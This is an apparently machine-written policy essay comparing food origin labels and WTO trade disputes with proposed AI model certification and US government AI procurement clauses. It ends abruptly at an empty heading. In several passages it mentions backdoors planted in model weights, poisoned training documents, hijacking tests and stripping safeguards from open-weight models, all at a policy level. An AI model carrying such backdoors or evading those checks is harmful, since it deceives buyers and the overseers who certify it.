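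The industrial producers can fairly complain that the rule stops them from stating where they make their cheese, though the PDO producers are also fair in replying that shoppers will confuse "Camembert made in Normandy" with "Camembert de Normandie". In a press release from CNAOL, which represents dairy producers with protected names, the head of the PDO group told the companies to stop imitating the PDO, which they had chosen not to join.

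Either specification would have favoured some producers. The raw-milk rule shields small producers from much larger ones, while admitting pasteurised cheese could have let industrial companies dominate the protected name. Knowing who benefits from a rule is therefore not enough to show whether it resulted from capture. It helps to ask whether the rule serves the label's stated purpose. Requiring raw milk is reasonable for a label about tradition and flavour, but would be strange for one about safety, because pasteurisation kills dangerous bacteria.

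An AI standard could require developers to monitor how people use a model and to be able to withdraw it. Companies that sell access to closed models could comply, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The requirement would remove cheap competitors, but it would also address a real danger, since users can strip the safeguards from open weights. A standard could instead measure how much extra training it takes to make a model dangerous. An open-weight developer could then compete by filtering its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A closed developer with poor security would not pass just because it kept its weights private.

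### Did Comté's producers gain market power?

Some GI groups also limit how much their members may produce, which would normally raise prices. Hassan, Monier-Dilhan and Orozco (2011) note in *Measuring Consumers' Attachment to Geographical Indications* that limited production areas and exclusive names have led people to suspect producers of monopoly power. Comté, a hard cheese from eastern France, is a good test because the government approved its producers' plans to control supply.

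Mérel (2009), in *Measuring market power in the French Comté cheese market*, used quarterly wholesale data from 1985 to 2005. Studies of this kind typically estimate a number θ in

price − marginal cost = θ × the mark-up a monopolist would charge,

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If θ is 0, producers compete fully, and if it is 1, they act together as a monopolist would. Economists can rarely observe marginal cost, so they look for events that make buyers more or less sensitive to price. A monopolist would respond by changing its price even if its costs stayed the same, while competing producers would not. Mérel used three such influences on demand and allowed for the EU's quotas on milk.

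Mérel clearly rejected monopoly in the French Comté cheese market, and the estimate of market power was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version, *Is There Market Power in the French Comte Cheese Market?* (Mérel, 2008), also rejected weak forms of Cournot oligopoly, in which a few firms each hold back output to keep the price up. The supply controls seem to have had little effect on consumer prices.

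Comté's makers had a legal way to restrict supply and a reason to use it, yet the suspicion turned out to be mostly wrong. Competition from similar cheeses may explain this, since a shopper who finds Comté too expensive can buy Gruyère. The result covers only one cheese, and it doesn't rule out that some people in the industry gained at the expense of others. Merel's *Efficiency and Redistribution in the French Comte Cheese Market* considers the case where cheese-makers can push down the price they pay farmers for milk as well as raise the price of cheese.

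If similar competition limits what certified AI developers can charge, a voluntary certificate is unlikely to earn them large profits, because buyers can choose uncertified models. A compulsory certificate is more dangerous because a hospital that may use only certified models can't switch to uncertified ones when certified developers raise prices. The group that writes the standard can also limit supply without a production quota. Deconinck and colleagues cite an argument by Pierre Mérel and Richard Sexton that producers can extract money from consumers by setting quality higher than consumers would choose. In AI, the equivalent would be an expensive requirement that adds little safety.

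### A $2 million certificate

A requirement can favour large firms even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose certifying a model costs $2 million, whatever its size.

| Model | Cost of training | Certificate as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's model | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| South Korea's Motif 3 | About $15 million | 13% |
| Small developer's model | $5 million | 40% |
| Adapted open-weight model | $50,000 | 4,000% |

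The large developer would barely notice the cost and might even welcome the requirement. If small rivals take $10 million of its profits each year and the requirement drives them out, the large developer gains $8 million in the first year, net of the cost of its own certificate. The small developer would pay more than the table shows, because every retrained version would need a new certificate, and four releases a year would cost it $8 million.

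A high cost is not by itself evidence of capture, because repeating part of a training run or testing for backdoors is expensive, and a cheap scheme may check very little. The problem is how to share the cost. If every developer paid 0.2 per cent of its training costs, a small developer that spent $5 million on training would pay $10,000 of a $2 million certification bill, and others would have to cover the remaining $1.99 million. Five large developers could cover ten small ones by paying an extra $3.98 million each. For a large developer with a $1 billion model, the total bill would then be about 0.6 per cent of the model's cost. Fairly Trained already charges small companies less than large ones. A scheme could also require less work on models that are too weak to do much harm.

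Lower fees would not be enough for everyone. A company that gives its weights away may have no sales to cover even a small fee. A two-person company that adapts Alibaba's Qwen has never seen the data Qwen was trained on, so it couldn't meet a standard that requires records of every stage, however low the fee. Such a standard would favour companies that pre-train their own models and those whose supplier is willing to share its records.

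A better scheme would certify a base model once and let the companies that adapt it certify only their own changes. Fingerprinting could often confirm which base they used without the original developer's help. If the original developer would not provide records, the certificate could mark the early stages of training as unknown, and buyers could decide what further tests to run.

### Who may certify

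Controlling the certifier can be as valuable as controlling the standard. The US Cyber Trust Mark, for example, is a planned voluntary security label for internet-connected household devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) owns the scheme, but private companies will decide which products receive the label, and one of them, the lead administrator, recommends standards and tests.

In December 2024 the FCC gave the leading role to UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. In June 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC began investigating UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its laboratories in China. UL withdrew that December. In its letter, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, UL mentioned discussions with the FCC and "other considerations".

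Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports the disagreement within the FCC. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said an administrator had to be "pretty clean" of concerns about ties to China. Commissioner Anna Gomez thought the concern was easy to mitigate and saw no need to pause the programme. A UL laboratory in China might create a real risk if it handled unpublished security flaws, but the FCC could perhaps have kept sensitive work away from that laboratory.

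The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) describes ioXt, UL's replacement, as an independent, US-based non-profit. An undated Orange County Business Journal article, *Google, T-Mobile Among Partners of ioXt Alliance*, describes it as backed by large technology companies, with major manufacturers on its board. If that is still true, companies that may want the label have a say in the organisation that recommends the label's requirements.

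This creates an opportunity for capture, but there is no sign that anybody has exploited it. The FCC keeps the final say over the scheme and plans to publish UL's initial recommendations for comment. It also requires ioXt to submit independently audited accounts every year. Still, UL withdrew after an investigation into its foreign ties, and the FCC replaced it with an organisation that seems to have close ties to industry. A government worried only about foreign influence could easily overlook industry influence, and vice versa.

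The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) sets out clearer rules for other certifiers. Applications are open until further notice, and certifiers must be accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17065. They automatically lose their authority if they become affiliated with a maker of equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of products it considers a threat to national security. Published criteria like these let certifiers know in advance which affiliations would disqualify them, and make it harder for officials to favour a particular certifier.

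An AI scheme would need similar rules, but a ban on all ties to China would make Chinese developers harder to certify. A certifier without staff in Beijing to inspect Z.ai's training records on site might have to refuse the company's application.

The dispute also delayed the label. The government announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023. The FCC now hopes to see it on products in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*.

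### Appeals and expiry dates

Open membership is the simplest protection against capture. Anyone who meets the published criteria should get the certificate, and the owner of an American certification mark can already lose the mark for refusing a qualified applicant. An open-membership rule stops members from shutting out a rival they dislike, but not from writing criteria that the rival can't meet. For example, Lactalis could sell cheese as Camembert de Normandie, but only if it used raw milk and followed the rest of the specification.

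Excluded firms therefore also need a way to challenge the criteria. When French producers want to create or change a protected area, a committee appointed by INAO proposes a boundary, and any interested party can object before INAO decides. The French government and the European Commission must then approve the result. These steps make it harder for one group of producers to control the outcome, but they are slow. The camembert makers waited about two years for the Conseil d'État's decision. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had a successor by August, so a developer that won its appeal after two years would receive a certificate for a model few people still used. An AI scheme would need to decide appeals within weeks, using experts who don't work for the appellant's competitors.

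Expiry dates can help too, depending on what expires. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes a proposal, open for comment until 23 December, that would require manufacturers to renew their Cyber Trust Mark certifications every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and security cameras. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, adds that the FCC wants views on how to handle complaints and administrators that withdraw.

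Renewal makes a manufacturer show again that its product meets the requirements, without making the FCC show that the requirements are still worth having. Each renewal also adds a fixed cost that small firms find harder to bear. An expiry date on the requirements themselves would make the standard-setter justify keeping them. Chianti's growers, for example, would have had to defend their boundary about 20 times in two centuries if it had lapsed every ten years.

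A committee full of incumbents might renew its own rules without good reason, so it should have to produce evidence for them. The certifier could run the same safety tests on 20 models that meet a requirement and 20 that fail only that requirement. If the two groups do equally well, the requirement is probably keeping out competitors without making anyone safer. If the second group does much worse, the requirement should stay, even though incumbents like it. This comparison would not work for requirements meant to prevent hidden backdoors, which ordinary tests can miss. Incumbents will find it easiest to defend expensive rules as protection against backdoors, whether or not the rules do any good.

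## When does a label become a trade barrier?

The sixth premise of the case for certification is that foreign models are treated fairly, so that a developer abroad can earn the same certificate for the same safety work. A developer that loses out under an unfair rule can complain to the body that wrote it, and a foreign developer can also ask its government to bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO has not ruled on an AI certificate, but it has ruled on labels for cheese, beef and tuna. In all three cases the label had a respectable aim, but the judges objected to how the scheme worked.

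### The tests in the treaties

Three WTO treaties matter most for labels. GATT covers trade in goods, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers technical rules and labels for goods, and TRIPS covers intellectual property, including geographical indications (GIs).

| Question | Articles | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure treat imports worse? | GATT III:4, TBT 2.1, TRIPS 3.1 | Foreign products and owners of rights must do at least as well as domestic ones |
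| Does it favour one foreign country over another? | GATT I:1, TBT 2.1, TRIPS 4 | A benefit for one country's products or nationals must go to every member's |
| Does a legitimate aim explain the difference? | TBT 2.1, GATT XX | The harm to imports must follow from the aim, without arbitrary discrimination |
| Would a less restrictive measure do as well? | TBT 2.2 | The measure must not restrict trade more than the aim needs |

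A measure can treat imports worse without mentioning nationality. If a government required every AI developer to keep its training records in English, a Korean company would have to pay for translation and an American one would not. The government would then need to show that the difference came only from a legitimate aim, such as letting inspectors read the records.

The two main treaties differ on which aims can justify a label. GATT's Article XX has a fixed list, including the protection of human health and the conservation of natural resources. The list in TBT's Article 2.2 is open-ended. It includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices and the protection of health, safety and the environment, as da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) notes in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. A label can therefore have a legitimate aim under TBT but no defence under GATT.

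Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* forbids technical rules that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Judges compare the measure with alternatives that the government could reasonably have used. Suppose a country has 50 domestic AI models on sale, 10 of them easy to hijack, and 50 foreign ones, 20 of them easy to hijack. Banning the foreign models would remove those 20 along with 30 good ones, and leave the 10 bad domestic models on sale. If the government instead tested every model, with a test that catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and never fails a good one, it would remove 27 bad models, leave 3 and keep all the good ones on sale.

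| | Ban on foreign models | Test for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign models excluded | 50 | 18 |
| Domestic models excluded | 0 | 9 |
| Bad models still on sale | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 73 (4%) |

The test protects buyers better than the ban and excludes fewer foreign models, so the ban would fail, even though foreign models in this example are twice as likely to be bad. If the test caught only 20 per cent of the bad models, 24 of the remaining 94 (26 per cent) would be bad. The test would then protect buyers less well than the ban, and the government would have a much better case. As with backdoors, the argument for judging models by country depends on how poor the tests are.

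### Europe's conditions for foreign names

In 1992 the European Community created a single system for protecting food names. A foreign name could be registered only if its country had an equivalent system and protected European names in return. Idaho's potato growers, for example, would have needed the US government to adopt a European-style law, even though a US certification mark already protected their name.

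The United States complained in 1999 and widened its complaint in 2003, when Australia brought a case too. Both countries argued that the system shut out foreign producers and weakened the rights of companies that already owned similar trademarks.

A WTO panel ruled in March 2005 that the equivalence and reciprocity conditions broke TRIPS 3.1 and GATT III:4. Europe also required foreign governments to examine applications, pass them on and take part in inspections, which the panel rejected for the same reason. European producers could count on their governments to do this, but a foreign producer's government might refuse. Europe argued that it did not apply the equivalence and reciprocity conditions to WTO members. The panel was not persuaded, and suggested that Europe amend the regulation to state that those conditions do not apply to WTO members.

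The panel did not object to inspection itself. The United States had argued that Europe was forcing other countries to adopt its inspection system, but the panel replied that inspectors were only checking whether a product met its specification, even abroad. It also let Europe register a GI that conflicted with an earlier trademark, within limits. The European Commission (2005) welcomed this as confirmation that GIs were legal and compatible with trademarks.

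Europe brought in a new regulation on 31 March 2006. According to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Protection of Trademarks and Geographical Indications for Agricultural Products and Foodstuffs*, the United States and Australia did not agree that it fully complied. But Lejeune (2025) explains in *Analyzing the Tools of International Norm Diffusion* that foreign producers can now apply directly to the Commission and defend their names in EU courts, as India's Darjeeling tea producers did against an underwear company.

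### Who owns feta and parmesan?

Countries still disagreed about which names belonged on the register after it opened to foreigners. The EU reserves "feta" for cheese from Greece, and its courts have held that "parmesan" evokes the protected name "Parmigiano Reggiano". In the United States, both are common names for kinds of cheese, and any dairy may use them. TRIPS permits both positions because Article 24.6 does not require a country to protect a foreign name that has become the common name for the product there.

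Lejeune reports that several countries and scholars consider geographical indications inherently protectionist, because they favour whoever made a product first and benefit European producers most. This criticism goes too far when shoppers still connect a name with a place, because the rule then prevents deception. It is more convincing for parmesan in America. If few shoppers in Wisconsin think their parmesan comes from Italy, a "made in Wisconsin" label would inform those few and restrict trade much less than banning the word "parmesan".

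The EU has enforced its view on exports to other countries. In 2022 its highest court ruled that Denmark had to stop its dairies from exporting cheese under the name "feta", even to countries that had no agreement with the EU to protect the name. The ruling cost Danish exporters sales and protected Greek producers from other European companies, but dairies in Wisconsin could still sell "feta" in those countries.

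The EU and the United States now write their positions on food names into trade deals. The EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, signed in January 2026, protects hundreds of European names, though some established South American producers may keep using local versions of "parmesan". In February 2026 Argentina, a Mercosur member, signed an agreement with the United States promising not to block American products merely because they use certain common cheese and meat names. Feta and parmesan are among the names in dispute. Argentina may find it hard to keep both promises when American producers export feta there. The EU and the United States did not resolve their own dispute in their joint statement of August 2025.

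An AI certificate could avoid this kind of dispute by using a new name that nobody needs in order to describe a product. A government that reserved the words "safe AI" for certified models would restrict ordinary language, much as the EU does with "parmesan".

### Records that told shoppers little

The US meat-origin rule required shops to state where the animals used for their fresh beef and pork had been born, raised and slaughtered, even if the animals had been imported alive. Congress passed the law in 2002, but opponents blocked its funding and it took effect only in 2008. Canada and Mexico, whose farmers sell live animals to American slaughterhouses, soon complained.

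A slaughterhouse that took only American cattle could put the same label on all its meat, but one that also took Canadian cattle had to separate and track the two groups. Suppose a plant slaughtered 1,000 cattle a day, 100 of them Canadian, and the separation and tracking cost $2,000 a day. The plant could avoid that cost by refusing the Canadian cattle, so it would want to pay $20 less for each of them.

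The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panel rulings, agreed in 2012 that the cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals. It also found that the record-keeping was out of proportion to the information that reached consumers, according to the WTO's case summary, *US – COOL* (2021). Companies had to trace every stage of an animal's life, but a label could list several countries without explaining what had happened in each, and meat served in restaurants needed no label. The aim of informing shoppers therefore did not account for the difference in treatment, and the rule broke TBT 2.1.

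The United States responded in 2013 by making the labels more precise. Shoppers got more information, but record-keeping became more burdensome and the exemptions stayed. In 2015 the Appellate Body ruled against the new version too. It could not decide in either round whether a less restrictive measure would have worked as well, so it left open whether a different mandatory origin label for meat would be lawful.

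The WTO cannot force a country to change its law, but it can authorise the countries that won the case to raise tariffs in return. In December 2015 its arbitrators set the annual limit on this retaliation at CAN$1.054 billion for Canada (about US$805 million) and US$227.758 million for Mexico. Bown and Brewster (2017), in *US–COOL Retaliation*, call this the second-largest award the WTO had made and argue that it was implausibly large. The two sums together equal more than a third of the $2.9 billion of cattle and pigs that the United States imported in 2014, while the labels were in force. Imports had fallen after the rule began, but the recession and a strong Canadian dollar would have reduced them anyway.

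Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork on 18 December 2015, three days before the WTO formally authorised the tariffs. Neither country imposed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* (2016) concludes that the repeal and a follow-up rule brought the United States into compliance.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Congressional Rider Repealing Country of Origin Labeling Sets Shameful Precedent* (2015) objected that 90 per cent of Americans strongly supported country-of-origin labels on fresh meat. The labels had not visibly changed what people bought, however. The paper was right that the WTO's rulings did not require Congress to stop informing shoppers. But the government had already lost twice at the WTO, and another attempt to fix the label would have risked a billion dollars a year in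 tariffs.

### A tuna label that survived

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Crews can catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding them with a net, which is called setting on dolphins. The United States does not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin safe" label. Mexico, whose fleet relied on the method, complained in 2008.

The first panel found no discrimination, because Mexican crews could have changed their methods, as American crews had. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2012. It accepted that setting nets on dolphins was especially harmful, but other fishing methods also kill dolphins, and tuna caught by those methods elsewhere could carry the label without anyone certifying that no dolphins had died. The United States had to revise the rules twice.

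| Version | Main change | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Unlawful (2012) |
| 2013 | Captains using other methods had to certify that no dolphins were killed or seriously injured | Unlawful (2015), because the rules on observers left gaps for some high-risk fisheries |
| 2016 | Closed those gaps and added certification and tracking outside Mexico's main fishery | Lawful (2018) |

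Both sides accepted that the 2016 rules still put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage. According to the WTO (2018), the panels allowed this because the requirements were "calibrated" to the danger that each fishing method posed to dolphins in each part of the ocean. The disadvantage therefore followed from a legitimate aim, and the label also qualified for GATT's exception for conserving natural resources. The Appellate Body upheld the panels' findings.

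Mexico thought the comparison was unfair. It said it had reduced dolphin deaths to minimal levels but still faced paperwork and observers that other fleets did not, according to Reuters' *Mexico loses 10-year WTO battle over U.S. tuna labeling* (2018). The US government complained too, despite winning. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute* (2019), it said that the 2015 ruling relied on gaps that were not known to affect any actual fishery, and that few countries could afford a decade of litigation over an environmental label.

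The cost is a serious problem. While the case continued, the WTO authorised Mexico to retaliate against the United States by up to $163.23 million a year, and a poorer country might have dropped the label. But the 2012 ruling probably made the label more accurate. Before the ruling, "dolphin safe" tuna could come from a boat whose nets had killed dolphins, as long as the crew had not deliberately encircled them.

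### How AI certificates would fare

Suppose a government lets companies sell AI models only with a certificate, and that these treaties apply. A place certificate that only domestic developers can obtain would clearly treat foreign models worse. The government could defend it by saying that some foreign states might order a developer to insert a backdoor. But if the certificate depended on the seller's nationality, Composer 2 would pass even though its weights came from Moonshot. Like the original tuna label, the scheme would be strict about a risk in one place and ignore it in another.

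The government could instead require a label giving the developer's country and let buyers decide. Article IX of the GATT allows countries to require marks of origin on imported goods, as long as they keep the inconvenience to a minimum. Such a label would be easy to defend if it cost every developer about the same.

A lineage certificate raises the same issue as the meat labels. If companies needed detailed records only for foreign base models, the cheapest way to comply would be to build on American ones. A fairer rule would require the same records for Llama as for Qwen. It would also require companies to tell buyers exactly which releases they used, since a label that said only "contains foreign components" would repeat the mistake made with beef. With a list of exact releases, a hospital could check whether a warning applied to its software, which would help justify the cost of the records.

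A process certificate has the best chance of not becoming a trade barrier, since a developer in any country can meet it. Its requirements should vary with danger, as the tuna rules finally did. An agent that can send emails and run code needs stricter hijacking tests than a model that sorts photographs, whether it comes from Beijing or California. Under the reasoning in the European GI case, the certifier should also let Z.ai apply directly, without requiring the Chinese government to adopt an equivalent AI law or help with inspections. The certifier could still insist on seeing training records. If Chinese law stopped Z.ai from showing them, the certifier could refuse the certificate for lack of evidence, as it would with an American company that kept its records secret.

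Using an international standard would strengthen the government's position. Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, a measure that pursues a listed aim, such as safety, and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But da Fonseca Azevedo points out that the main international committee on AI standards has an American chair and few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. An international standard can therefore still reflect the interests of the countries that could afford to help write it.

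A voluntary certificate might still fall under these rules. Mexican companies could sell tuna without the dolphin-safe label, but the WTO still treated the scheme as a technical regulation because American law controlled all use of the term. The United States argued that a voluntary label should count only as a standard. A private certificate such as Fairly Trained's is less likely to fall under WTO rules, unless a government starts requiring it.

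### Is a model a good or a service?

All this assumes that an AI model is a good. A robot with a model inside it is a good, but a company that pays to send prompts to a model on someone else's servers seems to be buying a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because the buyer receives a lasting copy, as with a good, but nothing physical crosses a border. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that WTO members have been discussing such questions about electronic commerce for 25 years without settling them.

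Services come under a different treaty, GATS. It generally forbids a government from favouring one foreign country over another, but the government must treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in sectors where it has promised to, subject to any limits it listed. The same certificate could therefore be unlawful for model weights on a disk but lawful for access to the model over the internet. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that treating all generative AI as goods is untenable and starts its analysis from the rules on services.

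Ajunwa and Chang (2026), in *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, also think that the TBT Agreement probably leaves out AI systems, and propose extending it to standards for training data. Governments already bring AI rules to the WTO's TBT committee. The EU notified the committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, and China questioned the law's definition of AI and its provisions on access to source code there. Da Fonseca Azevedo counts about 500 notifications on digital products by July 2024 and 51 formal concerns. A government can raise a concern while a rule is still a draft, and doing so is much cheaper than ten years of litigation, though it doesn't produce a ruling.

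### Security, government buyers and the missing judges

A government that wanted to exclude Chinese models would probably cite security as its reason. GATT's Article XXI lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. GATS has a similar exception. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, and the US Trade Representative used this argument to defend American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

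In 2022 a WTO panel considered an American rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States said the rule protected its security after Beijing tightened its control of the city. The panel ruled that relations had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency, so the WTO's security exception did not apply. By that reasoning, general distrust of Chinese technology would not justify a discriminatory AI label, though evidence that a government had ordered backdoors might.

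The Hong Kong ruling had no practical effect, because the United States appealed to an Appellate Body with no members. It had blocked new appointments for years, partly because it believed judges were inventing rules in disputes such as the tuna case, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely by appealing. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. China could therefore get a final decision on a European AI certificate more easily than on an American one.

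Government purchasing is largely exempt as well. GATT's Article III:8 removes the duty of equal treatment when a government buys goods for its own use, and the TBT Agreement does not cover government purchasing specifications. A separate procurement agreement restores much of that duty among its signatories, which include the United States, EU members and South Korea, but not China. A US agency can therefore refuse to buy a Chinese model without breaking these rules, but refusing a French one may be harder to defend. If the agency also made its suppliers avoid Chinese models in their private business, the rule would be harder to describe as a choice about the government's own purchases.

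Because of these exceptions and the lack of a working appeals process, trade law is unlikely to stop a large country determined to exclude foreign models. A government can still use the tests to check whether its own scheme protects buyers or domestic companies.

### Recognising another country's certificate

Singapore has shown how countries can keep their own labels without making foreign companies repeat the same checks. In 2020 it introduced a four-level cybersecurity label for household devices such as cameras and smart locks. For the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password. For the second, it also declares that it followed secure design practices. A laboratory examines the software for the third level and tries to break into the device for the fourth.

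Singapore has made recognition agreements with countries including Finland, Germany and South Korea. A device with Germany's label, which relies on the maker's own declaration, counts as meeting the second level in Singapore. Finland's label involves more testing and counts as the third. The partners had to agree only on how their labels compared, not on a single standard.

Mutual recognition could save AI developers a lot of money. If each of four countries charged $2 million to certify a model, certification for all four would cost $8 million. If the countries accepted each other's certificates, a developer could pay $2 million in one country and, say, $100,000 to register the certificate in each of the other three, for a total of $2.3 million. Small developers would gain most, because the larger sum might keep them out of foreign markets.

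Under Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, countries should accept each other's test results for goods when they are satisfied that the methods are equivalent, and Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition. Mutual recognition requires countries to trust each other's inspectors. If one partner were lenient, careless developers would apply for certification there and sell in all the partner countries, so the partners would need to recheck some of each other's work and be able to suspend recognition.

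A group of allies could also use recognition to exclude everyone else. To prevent that, the group would have to publish its conditions and admit any certifier that met them, including those in non-allied countries. A certifier in Singapore might be able to inspect Z.ai's records in Beijing more easily than an American one could, and its findings might persuade American buyers more than a Chinese certifier's would.

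For AI, countries could start with the checks that are easiest to repeat, such as hijacking tests and fingerprinting. The American and British institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. Training audits are harder to repeat, so inspectors from both countries could conduct them together.

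## Government rules on where a model comes from

In 2026 the US government adopted or considered several rules that depend on an AI model's country of origin or the models it was derived from. Most apply to the government's own purchases, so WTO law barely limits them. The questions trade judges ask are still a good way to assess these rules: whether the rule treats foreign models worse, whether a legitimate aim explains the difference, and whether a less restrictive rule would work equally well.

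### The ban on foreign components

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause for contracts to supply AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSAR 552.239-7001). The clause would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any AI component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity.

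GSA's draft contract clause defined "American AI Systems" only as systems "developed and produced in the United States". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an alert from a law firm, mistakenly criticizes the draft for leaving the term undefined, but the definition doesn't settle whether a model is American if a company pre-trained it in one country and retrained it in another. The draft's ban on foreign components would have excluded Cursor's Composer 2, because its weights came from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Read literally, the ban would also have excluded an American model that relied on a software library from Canada.

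The draft took its definition from M-25-22, a 2025 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies to buy American AI as far as they can. That is an industrial policy, but the clause's title refers to safeguarding, and most of its text concerns government data, such as who may see it and whether a developer may train on it. Protecting data doesn't explain a ban on foreign components, because a French model can run on an American agency's servers without sending anything to France.

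Contractors would have had to list their AI systems within 30 days of winning a contract and supply existing commercial documents on request. The draft didn't require anyone to compare fingerprints or inspect training logs, so a contractor could have relied on its supplier's word. It would have let the government run its own automated tests of safety, truthfulness and bias on any system it bought. GSA therefore already had a less restrictive way to find many unsafe models, though the tests wouldn't reliably find backdoors.

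### From "only" to "maximise"

Industry strongly opposed the draft, and GSA published a new version on 17 June. It replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that meet three criteria. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists them as follows.

- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to US law develops, manages and operates the model.
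- No foreign government can compel the disclosure of government data or of details that could compromise the model. Nobody under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government develops or operates its core parts.
- Any foreign components are incidental, such as open-source software or published research, and bring no security risk or foreign control.

A French developer would have failed the first criterion however safe its model was. But contractors could still have used the model if no American one met their needs, an exception the March draft did not allow. The outcome for Composer 2 is less clear. Cursor is American and operates the model, but officials would have had to decide whether Kimi K2.5 was an incidental open-source component or the core of the product, and its trillion weights would have made it hard to call incidental.

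Under the June draft, a contractor could show compliance by writing the requirements into its suppliers' contracts or collecting signed statements from them. It did not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Without the weights, GSA could not have used the more accurate kind of fingerprinting to check a product's ancestry. The less accurate kind, which relies only on prompting the model, makes too many errors to justify cancelling a contract.

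GSA seems to have known that nationality was an imperfect measure of the danger. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control that could covertly change a model while the contractor stayed the same. An American company that downloads each new release of Qwen could unknowingly receive such a change. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, which would give GSA time to test the new one.

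### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the policy immediately, before it took effect on 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

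The final clause still has requirements about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors need not pass these requirements on for "fully open" models or for open-source components. A model is fully open if anyone can inspect its architecture, weights, code and training data. A model whose developer releases only the weights doesn't qualify, whether it is Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

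This distinction depends on what outsiders can examine, so a developer in any country can qualify. It also has a plausible safety purpose, since researchers who have the training data can search it for problems, though they could still miss a few hundred poisoned documents. The exemption only removes the duty to impose the origin requirements on someone else. The main contractor is still responsible for complying with the clause.

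The lack of an exemption for open weights may matter less than it seems. The clause counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. If a contractor runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba never receives the data, so the contractor seems to have nobody to pass the duties to. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the earlier version of these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that puts its weights on the internet may not know who uses them and has little reason to sign anything.

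Nvidia objected that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is right for protecting data, since the author of a downloaded model never sees it, but wrong for backdoors, which are in the model's weights. Nvidia also has an interest in how these rules are written, because many of its Nemotron models were built from Qwen models.

Another change limits the clause to cases where the government is buying AI, which makes it easier to defend as a decision about the government's own purchases. A contractor can use a Chinese model for internal work as long as the government doesn't receive or use the model, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

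### What companies said about the clause

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the June draft might exclude open-source AI. ACT (2026), which represents small software companies, asked GSA to replace its absolute language about foreign components with a risk-based standard. It also wanted the requirements to depend on how much government data a model handles and how sensitive that data is. A chatbot that answers questions about park opening hours would then need fewer checks than one that reads tax returns.

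ACT's proposal resembles the tuna rules the WTO finally accepted, which were stricter where dolphins faced more danger. It would also help ACT's members, who often build on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Large developers that pre-train their own models lose little from strict rules on components.

The final version got a better reception, although most of the argument was about political bias. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling the final version a significant improvement and a stronger basis for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

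The clause's most useful terms for safety may be those that apply regardless of a model's origin. Contractors must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, and the government can suspend a model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the clause's combination of notice of a change, access to the replacement model and the right to test it. Such terms would protect a buyer from a bad update whether the developer is American or Chinese.

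### The order against DeepSeek

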